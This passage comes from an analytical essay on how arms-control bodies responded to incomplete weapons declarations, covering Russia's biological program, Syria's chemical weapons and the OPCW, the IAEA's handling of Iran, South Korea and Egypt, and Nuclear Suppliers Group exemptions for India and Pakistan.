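Kelly blames competition for political attention. Britain and the United States were dealing with many other consequences of the Soviet collapse, and by the mid-1990s they had other sensitive business with Russia that looked more likely to succeed. The visits had confirmed their intelligence without producing a "smoking gun". The treaty allows the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected breach, but Russia could have vetoed an inquiry.

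Nobody seems to have anticipated how badly the American drug industry would react to the Pfizer visits. In Kelly's view, that reaction contributed to Washington's rejection of a draft protocol in July 2001. The protocol would have given the biological weapons treaty a binding verification system, which it had lacked for three decades.

The United States' declarations also had gaps. *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002) reports that the New York Times revealed three secret American projects in September 2001, including a model of a Soviet anthrax bomblet and a mock germ factory. The Pentagon said that the work was defensive and therefore legal, but diplomats told Rissanen that the United States had not reported it in its yearly declarations. Some experts considered the projects a violation, but there was no agreed way to determine whether they were.

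At a treaty conference in November 2001, the American official John Bolton publicly accused Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya, Sudan and Syria of running secret biological weapons programs. He did not name Russia, but said the United States would contact some other countries privately. The United States also wanted the conference to call on members in breach to end their programs. Several governments resisted, including some he had not accused. They feared that acknowledging secret programs and then doing nothing about them would weaken the treaty. If members do not intend to act on a finding of non-compliance, the finding may mainly show that they are weak.

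Five months later, the Bush administration declined to certify that Russia was complying with the treaty. The refusal was a kind of penalty, but it obstructed an American program to reduce the danger from Russia's weapons complex. By 2012, according to the Bangor Daily News, Russia's official policy was to deny that the Soviet Union had produced biological weapons, although Yeltsin had earlier confirmed the secret program to senior American officials.

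### Whether Russia would have disclosed more

The trilateral process confirmed Pasechnik's account of the sites the teams saw, produced evidence of Soviet violations from 1975 to 1991, and encouraged Yeltsin's admission. Obolensk dismantled some of its equipment, and Berdsk and Omutninsk changed their use. Kelly is unsure how much of this the visits caused, since the Russian economy was also pushing weapons institutes toward civilian work. But Russia kept its military laboratories closed to the teams, and many of the senior directors who had run Biopreparat's illegal work still had their jobs in 2002.

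Britain and the United States could probably have obtained a fuller written account in 1992 or 1993. Pressure backed by defectors' evidence had already led to Gorbachev's invitation and contributed to Yeltsin's admission. Russia also wanted foreign investment and help converting weapons plants. The joint statement envisaged both, but the three governments never carried out those parts. London and Washington could have made such help conditional on a complete account, much as Washington had made new arms treaties conditional on the demolition of the Krasnoyarsk radar.

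Access to the military laboratories would have been much harder to get. Gorbachev tried to end the program and failed, and so did Yeltsin, according to a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. If Yeltsin could not make his own military obey him, threatening him might have weakened him without securing access. Even so, Britain and the United States gave up some of their influence when they agreed to exclude the most important sites from the first visits.

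An incomplete account does not prove that a government still has weapons. Kelly compared Russia with Iraq because both governments had denied everything until a defector exposed their programs, and had then admitted only part of the truth. He thought it "remotely possible" that both had ended their programs. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003, a year after Kelly wrote, and found no stockpiles.

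### What Syria gave up

Syria is a very different case. The Chemical Weapons Convention is binding, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has inspectors to verify members' declarations and can suspend a member's rights. Syria was a weak state in a civil war, and no treaty depended on its participation.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus. The attack killed more than 1,400 civilians, according to Sio (2026), *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* reports that the government agreed to hand over its weapons under pressure from Russia and the United States, and to avert air strikes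 by Washington and its allies.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Other countries helped remove and destroy them. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. This was a major concession for a government fighting for survival, and it came within about a year.

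Inspectors began to find gaps in Syria's declaration in 2014. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) lists 26 issues reported since then, of which Syria had settled only seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons, and inspectors came to suspect more than 100 others.

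The attacks also continued. In April 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine (SNHR, a Syrian human rights monitor, summarizes the report). Chlorine has many civilian uses, but Syria should no longer have had sarin, a nerve agent. The government had either kept some or made more, so the use of sarin was strong evidence that its declarations were false.

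### A penalty with little effect

In July 2020, the OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the Ltamenah attacks, declare any remaining chemical weapons and resolve the outstanding questions about its original declaration. Syria did none of these things. The following April, OPCW members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's voting rights, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. Russia, China and Iran voted against. It was the first time the organization had imposed this penalty on a member.

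Members waited seven years after the first serious doubts and then imposed a mild penalty. Assad lost his vote in a body whose decisions he was already ignoring. He kept the weapons and Russia's support, and he still did not complete any of the three measures. A penalty can work as the enforcement account expects only if it takes away something the offender values more than the breach.

### What inspectors found after Assad

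Inspectors began visiting suspected sites in March 2025, three months after rebels overthrew Assad. By May 2026 they had been to more than 20. The new government gave them documents and let them interview former weapons experts. At one site, samples from buried barrels contained chemical warfare agents.

The most important discovery came in May 2026, when inspectors visiting undeclared sites in Syria's northern coastal and central areas found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads SNHR, says inspectors found more than 70 bombs and rockets, along with ingredients for sarin. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* he calls the 2013 declaration a deliberate fraud. It is hard to blame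 poor record-keeping alone for the undeclared rockets, especially since Assad's government used chemical weapons after supposedly giving them up.

In June 2026, Syria's new government corrected the declaration by adding a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions. The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first declared chemical weapons in Syria whose destruction it had verified since 2014. In early November, its inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

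Even with full cooperation, the accounting of Syria's chemical weapons may never be complete. Assad's government hid or destroyed records, and some sites have land mines and damaged buildings. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after his fall, so inspectors may no longer be able to establish what some of them held. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a location reported to inspectors, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

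The OPCW has treated the new government much more gently than the old one. Its members had said that Syria would regain its rights only after completing every measure in the 2020 decision, but in November 2025 they allowed the council to take progress into account. The council restored Syria's rights by consensus in July 2026, although the OPCW had reported as late as May that Syria had not completed any of the measures.

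The OPCW relaxed the condition after access had improved, and restored Syria's rights only after the May discovery and the corrected declaration. The new government also seems to have the problems that the managerial account describes. According to the OPCW, it lacks protective equipment, trained staff and expertise in destroying chemicals. Equipment and training would have done little good under Assad, because his government was using chemical weapons and hiding what it had. The new government also has other reasons to cooperate. The day before the council restored Syria's rights, the United States announced that it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism (AP, 2026).

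### Whether completeness was worth insisting on

In 2013, other governments were right to remove Syria's declared chemicals without waiting for a complete declaration. Delay would have left 1,300 tonnes in a country at war, and inspectors did not yet know what was missing. But the deal also had terrible consequences, since Assad kept enough chemical weapons, or enough ability to make them, to go on attacking Syrians for years. A government can attack a town with only a few such weapons, so the 70 or so bombs and rockets found in 2026 matter even though the original arsenal was much larger.

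The United States and its allies could have taken the chemicals and kept threatening force until Syria answered the inspectors' questions. Their influence was greatest in the autumn of 2013, when Assad expected air strikes, and it declined after the chemicals had left Syria and the crisis had passed. A credible threat might have produced a fuller declaration, but it might also have failed, because Assad evidently valued the weapons he kept and Russia could veto any Security Council resolution to punish him. More pressure from the OPCW alone would probably have achieved little, since its inspectors had settled about a quarter of the issues in more than ten years of questioning.

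Their persistence was still useful. The OPCW never accepted the declaration as complete, so Assad's successors inherited a list of specific questions and suspected sites, and inspectors could start work within months. Britain and the United States left no comparable public record on Russia, and the reports from their visits were still classified when Kelly wrote in 2002.

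## The nuclear agency's leniency toward Iran, South Korea and Egypt

In 2015 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) closed an inquiry into Iran's past work on nuclear weapons so that a new nuclear agreement could go ahead, although Iran had not fully answered the agency's questions. Chemical weapons inspectors, by contrast, kept their questions about Syria open for more than a decade. The IAEA board had already been lenient with Iran in 2003, and with South Korea and Egypt soon afterward. None of the three is a leading member in the sense used here, but Iran had some of a leading member's bargaining power because it could shut inspectors out or leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as North Korea did in 2003.

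### What the board can do

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations and inspections. Each country must declare its nuclear material and the facilities that handle it. An optional additional protocol gives inspectors more power to investigate undeclared sites.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the agency's safeguards department, describes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009) how a breach is supposed to reach the UN Security Council. Inspectors report it to the director general, who passes the report to the board, a group of 35 governments. The board can then find the country non-compliant and call on it to correct the breach. Once the board has made a finding, it must report it to the Security Council, but the agency's statute sets no deadline. The agency can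 withhold its own assistance or suspend a member's rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that all countries must apply, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

In March 2004 the board found Libya, which had admitted to a secret nuclear weapons program, in non-compliance. It commended Libya for cooperating and reported the case to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The United States ended one set of sanctions on Libya the following month. The board could therefore record a breach and still treat a cooperative country leniently.

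### Iran's promise in 2003

In August 2002, an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran had built undeclared nuclear facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the agency then found that Iran had imported uranium without reporting it, used some to test centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium), enriched some with lasers, and separated plutonium. Director General Mohamed ElBaradei reported these findings in November 2003, a year after he had called for "zero tolerance" of non-compliance.

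By then Iran had made a deal with the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany. In October, it promised to suspend enrichment, sign the additional protocol and cooperate fully with the investigation. The ministers replied that this should allow the board to resolve the immediate situation, which observers took to mean they would not seek to refer Iran to the Security Council. The board made no finding that November.

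Iran also gave the agency what it presented as a full account of its past work, but left out its work on the P-2, a more advanced centrifuge than the one it had declared. ElBaradei reported the omission in February 2004. In 2022, inspectors also found that uranium Iran had moved from a laboratory did not match its records. In February 2024, Iran supplied corrected figures, which implied that it had underreported the laboratory's uranium in its 2003–2004 declaration. It withdrew those figures eight months later, so the discrepancy is unresolved again.

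The suspension was incomplete too. Iran continued some enrichment-related work, agreed to more detailed terms in November 2004, and in August 2005 resumed converting uranium into forms used for enrichment. Still, the deal may have helped to stop Iran's work on nuclear weapons, which was more important. American intelligence later judged that Iranian military bodies had been developing such weapons until the fall of 2003 and then stopped. Iran also faced a possible referral at the time, and American troops were occupying Iraq next door, so the Europeans' offer deserves only part of the credit.

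### Undeclared experiments in South Korea and Egypt

In 2004, South Korea told the agency that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium in undeclared laboratory-scale experiments. Officials said they had discovered the experiments while preparing South Korea's first declaration under the additional protocol, and that the government had not known about or authorized them.

That November, the board's chairman called South Korea's failure to report "of serious concern." He also noted that the amounts of material were not significant and that South Korea had cooperated and taken corrective action. The board adopted no resolution and made no finding. Goldschmidt objects that the sensitive work went on for an extended period and that South Korea at first appeared to try to hide it.

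Egypt had not declared 67 kilograms of a uranium compound, 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 percent. Between 1990 and 2003, its researchers had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in laboratories the agency did not know about. Egypt said it had misunderstood the reporting rules for small amounts used in research. Scientific journals had published some of the work, which fits that explanation better than deliberate concealment. After ElBaradei reported the case in February 2005, the board again made no finding, and it did not ask for the report to be published.

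Goldschmidt believes politics played a dominant part in the board's decision on South Korea. A finding against South Korea would have been awkward because the board had not yet made one against Iran, whose violations were much more severe. South Korea was also taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear program. He thinks the board's treatment of South Korea then influenced its treatment of Egypt. If he is right, leniency spread from case to case through the board's own decisions, not because one offender imitated another.

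### The finding of 2005

The board finally found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September 2005. Its resolution relied on breaches that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003, although he had since reported that Iran had taken corrective measures. The main change was that Iran had resumed uranium conversion, which broke the suspension it had voluntarily agreed to with the Europeans. The resolution urged Iran to restore the suspension and take other steps that it had no legal duty to take. After Iran announced more centrifuge research in January 2006, the board reported Iran to the Security Council.

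The delay weakened the finding. In 2003, the board could have based it on fresh evidence of undeclared nuclear work. By September 2005, the finding looked like a penalty for leaving a voluntary deal, which made it easier for Iran to call the decision political. The board was entitled to act on the earlier breaches, but it had shown that it would overlook them as long as Iran gave the Europeans something else they wanted.

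### Goldschmidt's argument and the reply

Goldschmidt argues that the board must treat a government's failure to declare nuclear material as non-compliance if the failure lasts for years or the government conceals it. If the board excuses such failures in friendly countries, others can reasonably ask why it applies the rule to them. He does not accept small quantities as a defense, because the board did not treat Iran's undeclared experiments as trivial when they also involved arguably small quantities. He also rejects publication in a journal as a defense, since a government could then publish a little about a secret program and later claim to have made a minor reporting mistake.

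The case for leniency is that South Korea and Egypt cooperated and corrected their records. Goldschmidt accepts that both differed greatly from Iran, because the agency had no evidence of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment in either country. South Korea's cooperation also allowed the agency to conclude, by its report for 2007, that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use. The managerial account would predict this outcome for a country that had an incentive to clear its name and the means to do so.

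Egypt's record is less reassuring. At the end of 2004 the agency said it was still checking whether Egypt's declarations were correct and complete, but it left Egypt out of its next annual reports. Goldschmidt was still asking for an update four years later. A formal finding might have kept attention on the unanswered questions.

A state's cooperation is a better reason for a mild penalty than for no finding at all, as the Libyan case showed. Goldschmidt wanted the board to retroactively find South Korea and Egypt in non-compliance and send the findings to the Security Council for information only. He also proposed that any special report on a country should count as a report of non-compliance unless it stated otherwise. This rule could discourage officials from writing special reports, or governments from admitting mistakes. He thought officials were very unlikely to hold back reports, because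 the agency would lose credibility if it hid something that later proved serious. The risk that governments would stay silent seems greater, although Libya's experience should have reassured a government thinking of coming forward.

Goldschmidt says that Iran tried to exploit the inconsistencies, but the Iranian statements he quotes are weak evidence of this. In 2006, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization said that the referral "had no legal basis and contradicted the IAEA Statute and its practice". He may have been alluding to South Korea and Egypt with the word "practice", but he did not name them. The following year, Iran's ambassador argued that inspectors had never concluded that there was any "non-compliance". That was a quibble about wording, since ElBaradei had reported breaches of Iran's "obligation to comply", the phrase he also used about Libya.

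The comparison with South Korea and Egypt cannot have caused Iran's violations, because Iran committed them before the board considered either case. At most, it gave Iran a better argument against the referral. Goldschmidt's stronger example of a harmful precedent is the board's treatment of Iran. He writes in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the failure to make a finding in November 2003 had consequences "still felt today".

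### Closing the inquiry in 2015

Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 failed to settle the questions about Iran's past weapons work. In July 2015, Iran concluded a nuclear agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It also agreed with the IAEA on a schedule for answering the questions. Iran completed every step on time, but its answers were not necessarily complete or true.

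In the agency's final assessment that December, Director General Yukiya Amano concluded that, before the end of 2003, Iran had an organization suitable for coordinating work on a nuclear explosive. Some work had continued after 2003, but the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009, and it judged that Iran had not gone beyond studies and acquiring certain technical skills. Iran still denied having worked on weapons. Samples and satellite images did not support its explanation of what one building at Parchin, a military site, was for, but the board closed its consideration of the matter.

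In return, the other countries got limits that inspectors could measure. Iran could enrich uranium only to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. It could enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type, all at one site, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. It also applied the additional protocol again and disabled the core of a reactor that could have produced plutonium. Official reports indicated that Iran kept its side of the agreement until July 2019, fourteen months after President Trump withdrew the United States.

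Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran in early 2018 and revealed it that April. The files described a pre-2004 plan to build five nuclear warheads. They showed a more organized effort than Iran had ever admitted, though most of it dated from the period Amano had already identified. Iran dismissed the documents as inauthentic.

Inspectors later detected traces of processed uranium at three sites that Iran had not declared. Iran offered a possible explanation for one and suggested that sabotage might explain the others. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, said Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had tried to "sanitize" the sites. The agency could stop pursuing a question without accepting Iran's answer. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a Washington research group that favored referring Iran to the Security Council,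 points out that the agency called questions about two sites "no longer outstanding" but not "resolved".

The 2015 bargain was still reasonable. Iran had withheld a full account through years of sanctions, and the board could have lost strict limits on what Iran was doing at the time if it had insisted on one. The agreement also brought back the additional protocol, one of the legal grounds on which inspectors demanded access to the undeclared sites. The board's mistake was to close the inquiry without formally recording that Iran's answers were incomplete. It could have let the agreement proceed while keeping a list of open questions, as the chemical weapons inspectors did with Syria, although Iran might have refused those terms.

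### The finding of 2025 and the loss of inspections

By the spring of 2025, Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent. On 12 June, the board found it in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with the investigation of the uranium traces. UN Geneva (2025) reports that nineteen members voted for the resolution, three against, and eleven abstained. The resolution demanded credible explanations and access, but the board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council, as it had in 2005, to give Iran one more chance.

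Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined on 21 June. The vote is unlikely to have caused the attack, which Israel must have prepared well in advance. But the bombing made the board's offer of more time nearly useless. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation with it.

In September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections. By November, inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged, according to the IAEA (2025). Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used a provision of the 2015 agreement to restore the earlier UN sanctions. On 20 November, the board demanded full information about Iran's uranium, and Iran terminated the Cairo agreement the same day.

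American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped almost all its work there. On 9 September, the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The dispute over access to bombed sites was new, but the finding behind the referral still concerned the older uranium traces, as Al-Monitor (2026) explains.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador said the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". The European Union, citing the agency, said no technical obstacle prevented inspectors from returning (EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026)). Both claims may be partly true. Bombed tunnels and continuing strikes are dangerous, but they do not explain why Iran also refused to provide an updated report on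 its uranium.

The IAEA reported on 13 November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use. Inspectors had seen only the Bushehr power plant, in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Before the war, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs. The agency no longer knows where that uranium is. It has also never inspected a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran announced just before the first attack.

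At the end of November, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). As of early December, inspections of the bombed sites had not resumed.

### Iran's conduct

Neither leniency nor firmness reliably changed what Iran did. In 2003, leniency produced a partial suspension that lasted less than two years. After the referral in 2006, the Security Council adopted six resolutions, four of which imposed restrictions, and Iran ignored most of their demands. It also built an enrichment plant at Fordow and did not tell the agency until September 2009. The board called this "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations but made no new finding.

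Iran came closest to keeping its commitments between 2016 and 2019, when compliance brought relief from sanctions and a violation could bring them back. This fits the enforcement account better than the managerial one. But the United States removed that incentive by reimposing its sanctions while Iran was complying. The body that monitored the agreement did not decide who was in breach, so Iran could complain about the American withdrawal but not get a ruling.

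In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the countries behind the 2026 referral list the times since June 2025 that the board put off reporting Iran, and claim that the board's patience never improved Iran's cooperation. The statement overlooks the inspections that resumed in the fall of 2025. It also doesn't mention the military attacks, although the United States was both a sponsor of the referral and at war with Iran. Because of those attacks, the period cannot show what patience would have achieved in peacetime.

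### Inspectors' access

Iran often responded to criticism from the agency's board by reducing inspectors' access or expanding enrichment. This gave the board a practical reason to be lenient, since a stronger resolution could leave inspectors knowing less.

| Date | The board's decision | What Iran did afterward |
|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Announced within two days that it would stop applying the additional protocol |
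| June 2020 | Called for prompt access to suspected sites | Let inspectors in, but did not settle their questions |
| June 2022 | Called for answers about uranium traces | Had the agency remove monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 agreement |
| November 2024 | Ordered a comprehensive report on undeclared material | Announced the start-up of many advanced centrifuges |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Announced a new enrichment plant |
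| November 2025 | Demanded full information and access | Terminated the Cairo agreement |
| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Admitted inspectors to Bushehr days later, but tied wider access to a diplomatic deal |

The pattern has exceptions. In 2020, Iran opened suspected sites to inspectors after the board criticized it. The largest loss of access before the war, in February 2021, was part of Iran's response to American sanctions, so the board could not have prevented it by softening a resolution. The agency has since lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and says it cannot reconstruct the missing record.

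The access that leniency preserved was still valuable. Inspectors measured Iran's enriched uranium regularly until June 2025, so other governments knew how much Iran had and how close it was to weapons grade. But as the board came to rely on this access, Iran gained an easy way to punish any formal criticism, by limiting inspections.

### The board's standing

The board's patience may have helped it win votes. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that the board's November 2025 resolution passed by 19 votes to 3, with 12 abstentions. The referral ten months later received four more votes. The board's membership changes once a year, after a conference in September, so the same 35 countries were probably members both times. Some may have decided that Iran had been given enough time, though Iran's almost complete refusal of access in 2026 would have been a good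 reason to change their votes anyway.

Delay also put the board's credibility at risk. The board had been bound to report Iran since June 2025 but waited fifteen months, and the European Union supported the referral partly because it considered this step "crucial to uphold the Board's credibility". Governments that suspected the board of choosing when to apply its rules could point to the years between ElBaradei's report and the first referral, and to South Korea and Egypt, which it had never referred.

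By the time the board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2026, it had lost the support of Russia and China, which both have vetoes there. The two had let the council impose sanctions on Iran after 2006, but this time they voted against the referral and joined Iran in a statement saying the referral "lacks a legal basis" (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The UN's sanctions committee was already paralyzed (Kossaify, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, 2026). An earlier referral might not have changed either government's position, because they disagreed with Washington about much more than Iran. Iran still denies that the restored UN measures have any legal force, most recently in a letter of 2 December (Tehran Times, *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026).

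## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the exemption for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no inspectors and makes no formal findings, unlike the nuclear agency, whose board could use both against Iran but was slow to act. The group's 48 member governments agree by consensus on guidelines for exporting nuclear material, equipment and technology, and each applies them through its own export licenses. The group does not verify whether members apply the guidelines correctly, and it does not approve or block particular sales (Reitmann, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, 2025). It also has no way to settle disputes over what the guidelines mean or to punish or expel a member, according to McGoldrick in *The Road Ahead for Export Controls*. This makes it a nearly pure example of a non-binding forum. Its leading members are the large exporters, above all the United States, Russia and China.

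### The rule of 1992

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Seven exporting countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year to prevent a repeat. Britain, Canada and the United States wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that accepted full-scope safeguards, which are international inspections of all their nuclear facilities, not just the imported ones. France, which had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, refused.

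*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025) uses British archives to show that the other suppliers gave way, agreed on guidelines without full-scope safeguards, and then stopped meeting for more than thirteen years after September 1977. France was not solely responsible for the halt, because the Carter administration had turned its attention to a separate study of nuclear fuel. By 1976 Britain knew that Pakistan might be buying inverters, ordinary industrial devices that can also power centrifuges. With the meetings stopped, Britain had no forum in which to raise this and had to approach other suppliers one by one, so controls spread slowly and unevenly.

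France accepted full-scope safeguards in 1991, when it was also deciding to join the treaty. Stewart attributes the change to the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear program, so the other suppliers' patience probably contributed little.

The group adopted the rule in 1992 with two exceptions. One, later known as the grandfather clause, let members honor supply agreements made before the rule. The other let them supply a country that lacked full-scope safeguards if this was essential to the safety of an existing facility. Both exceptions were sensible, but each exporter decided for itself when they applied.

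### Russian fuel for Tarapur

Russia used both exceptions to trade with India. In the late 1990s it justified nuclear exports by citing a 1988 agreement, which McGoldrick describes as a general framework with no commitment to supply anything. Then it agreed to sell uranium fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, in western India. Inspections covered the reactors but not other Indian facilities.

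At a meeting in December 2000, the "overwhelming majority" of the group's 39 members said Russia's sale of uranium fuel to India was inconsistent with its commitments, according to the State Department statement *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India* (Reeker 2001). Russia shipped the fuel anyway. It claimed that the reactors needed the fuel to operate safely, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. This was a weak defense, since an operator can normally shut down a reactor that is running out of fuel.

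Reeker's statement called the shipment a violation and urged Russia to cancel the arrangement. This was about as close to a finding of non-compliance as the group could get, but it did not stop Russia from agreeing in March 2006 to supply Tarapur again under the same safety clause (RFE/RL (2006)).

Members tried to tighten the other exception, the grandfather clause. Vishwanathan reports in *‘Chinese Checkers’ At The Nuclear Suppliers Group* that in 2006 they agreed that anyone relying on the clause must produce documents, such as commercial contracts. Under the managerial account, this is the right kind of remedy, and China's conduct soon tested it.

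### The exemption of September 2008

The United States reached a civil nuclear agreement with India in July 2005, then spent three years changing its own laws and seeking the group's consent. The guidelines were voluntary, so it could have ignored them as Russia had. It evidently thought the group's permission was worth having, perhaps because it had criticized Russia so publicly.

Some members were reluctant, and a two-day meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement. The group met again on 4 September and adopted the American proposal by consensus two days later. WILPF, a women's peace organization that opposed the exemption, accused Washington of "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that had objected. Any one of them could have blocked the decision, as could China, but none wanted to be the one to do so. The consensus rule gave small members a veto, but they were in too weak a position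 to use it against a leading member with several powerful supporters, including France and Russia.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) allows members to sell reactors, fuel and related goods to India for civilian facilities under inspection. In return, India promised to:

- separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection
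- accept an additional protocol for the civilian facilities
- follow the group's guidelines in its own exports, and not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and work toward a treaty to end production of material for weapons.

The inspections were a real change, but several of India's other promises only committed it to continue what it was already doing, and none required it to change its weapons program. The exemption doesn't specify what would happen if India tested again. Members agreed only to meet if one of them thought circumstances required it. In *The Breach* (2010), Mark Hibbs, a nuclear trade specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the group missed an opportunity and should have made India sign the treaty banning nuclear tests. India might have refused, but the group had nothing comparable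 to offer it later.

### China's reactors in Pakistan

China joined the group in 2004. It had already built one reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, and had just agreed to build another. It told the other members that its 1991 cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered both. McGoldrick says this claim was dubious even then, because the agreement was reportedly another general framework. China also listed fuel and services for existing Pakistani reactors, but no new power reactors beyond Chashma-2. *Moving forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) reports that people who were present recalled China saying it did not intend to sell any more.

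News emerged in early 2010 that Chinese companies had negotiated contracts for the Chashma-3 and Chashma-4 reactors. *China, Pakistan, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs 2010) set out Beijing's options before that year's meeting in New Zealand: request an exemption like India's, claim that the 1991 agreement covered the new reactors, or ignore the guidelines. At the meeting, Chinese officials neither announced nor confirmed the sale. They read a short statement saying that all of China's current and future nuclear trade would comply with its commitments (Carnegie Endowment, *Nuclear Suppliers in New Zealand*, 2010).

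China eventually relied on the 1991 agreement. Vishwanathan reports that in mid-2011 China told the group it had informed the International Atomic Energy Agency of the planned reactors in 2004, in a declaration under its additional protocol. This was China's response to the demand for evidence, but such declarations are confidential, so the other members could not check it.

The group never agreed on how to respond. Washington wanted China to request an exemption. Some members feared that a request would expose them to Chinese pressure, or that China might threaten to leave if they refused. Others thought accepting the claim about the 1991 agreement would do the least damage, even though the claim was hard to believe. *The Future of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2011) describes a workshop where some participants said that stopping a small amount of trade was not worth the negotiation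 needed to agree on terms for Pakistan. The members again failed to reach consensus in Seattle in June 2012. The following year China agreed to sell Pakistan two more reactors, although the United States and others had told it that this would violate its commitments (Curtis, 2013, *U.S. Should Press China to Abide by NSG Rules*).

Members could have pressed China outside the group. Hibbs notes that China needed uranium from Australia, Canada and Kazakhstan, and help from foreign companies to build and export reactors. Nobody seems to have used either as leverage over the sales to Pakistan. In 2010 the United States wanted Chinese support for sanctions on Iran. The two new reactors would also be under inspection, so the immediate danger was modest. The group's usefulness also depended on keeping China, which had 60 percent of the reactors under construction worldwide. Hibbs and McGoldrick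 opposed trying to expel it.

### Whether the exemption caused the sales

Critics of the Indian exemption often blame it for China's sales, and the order of events supports them. Hibbs writes that China followed the group's rules from 2004 and held back when Pakistan asked for the two additional reactors. It moved ahead only after the group had opened trade with India. China had also let the exemption pass under American pressure, so it could reasonably expect similar treatment. Mushahid Hussain, who chaired the Pakistani senate's defense committee, called the American deal discriminatory and said it was meant "to prop up India against China" (Chaulia (2014)). The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, claims that China paced its talks with Pakistan to match those between Washington and New Delhi.

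But China had strong reasons to sell anyway. It had long supported Pakistan's nuclear program as a counterweight to India, and its nuclear industry wanted foreign customers. Chashma-2 was also due for completion in 2011, so Chinese companies would have been looking for the next contract in 2010. The six years without a new sale are weaker evidence of restraint if China was busy building the previous reactor for much of that time.

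China cited an old framework agreement, as Russia had done in the 1990s, instead of asking the group for an exemption for Pakistan. This suggests that the Indian exemption was not its model. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, suggests that China didn't ask because the group might have refused, and China could then have gone ahead only in open violation. Pakistan was a much harder case than India because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

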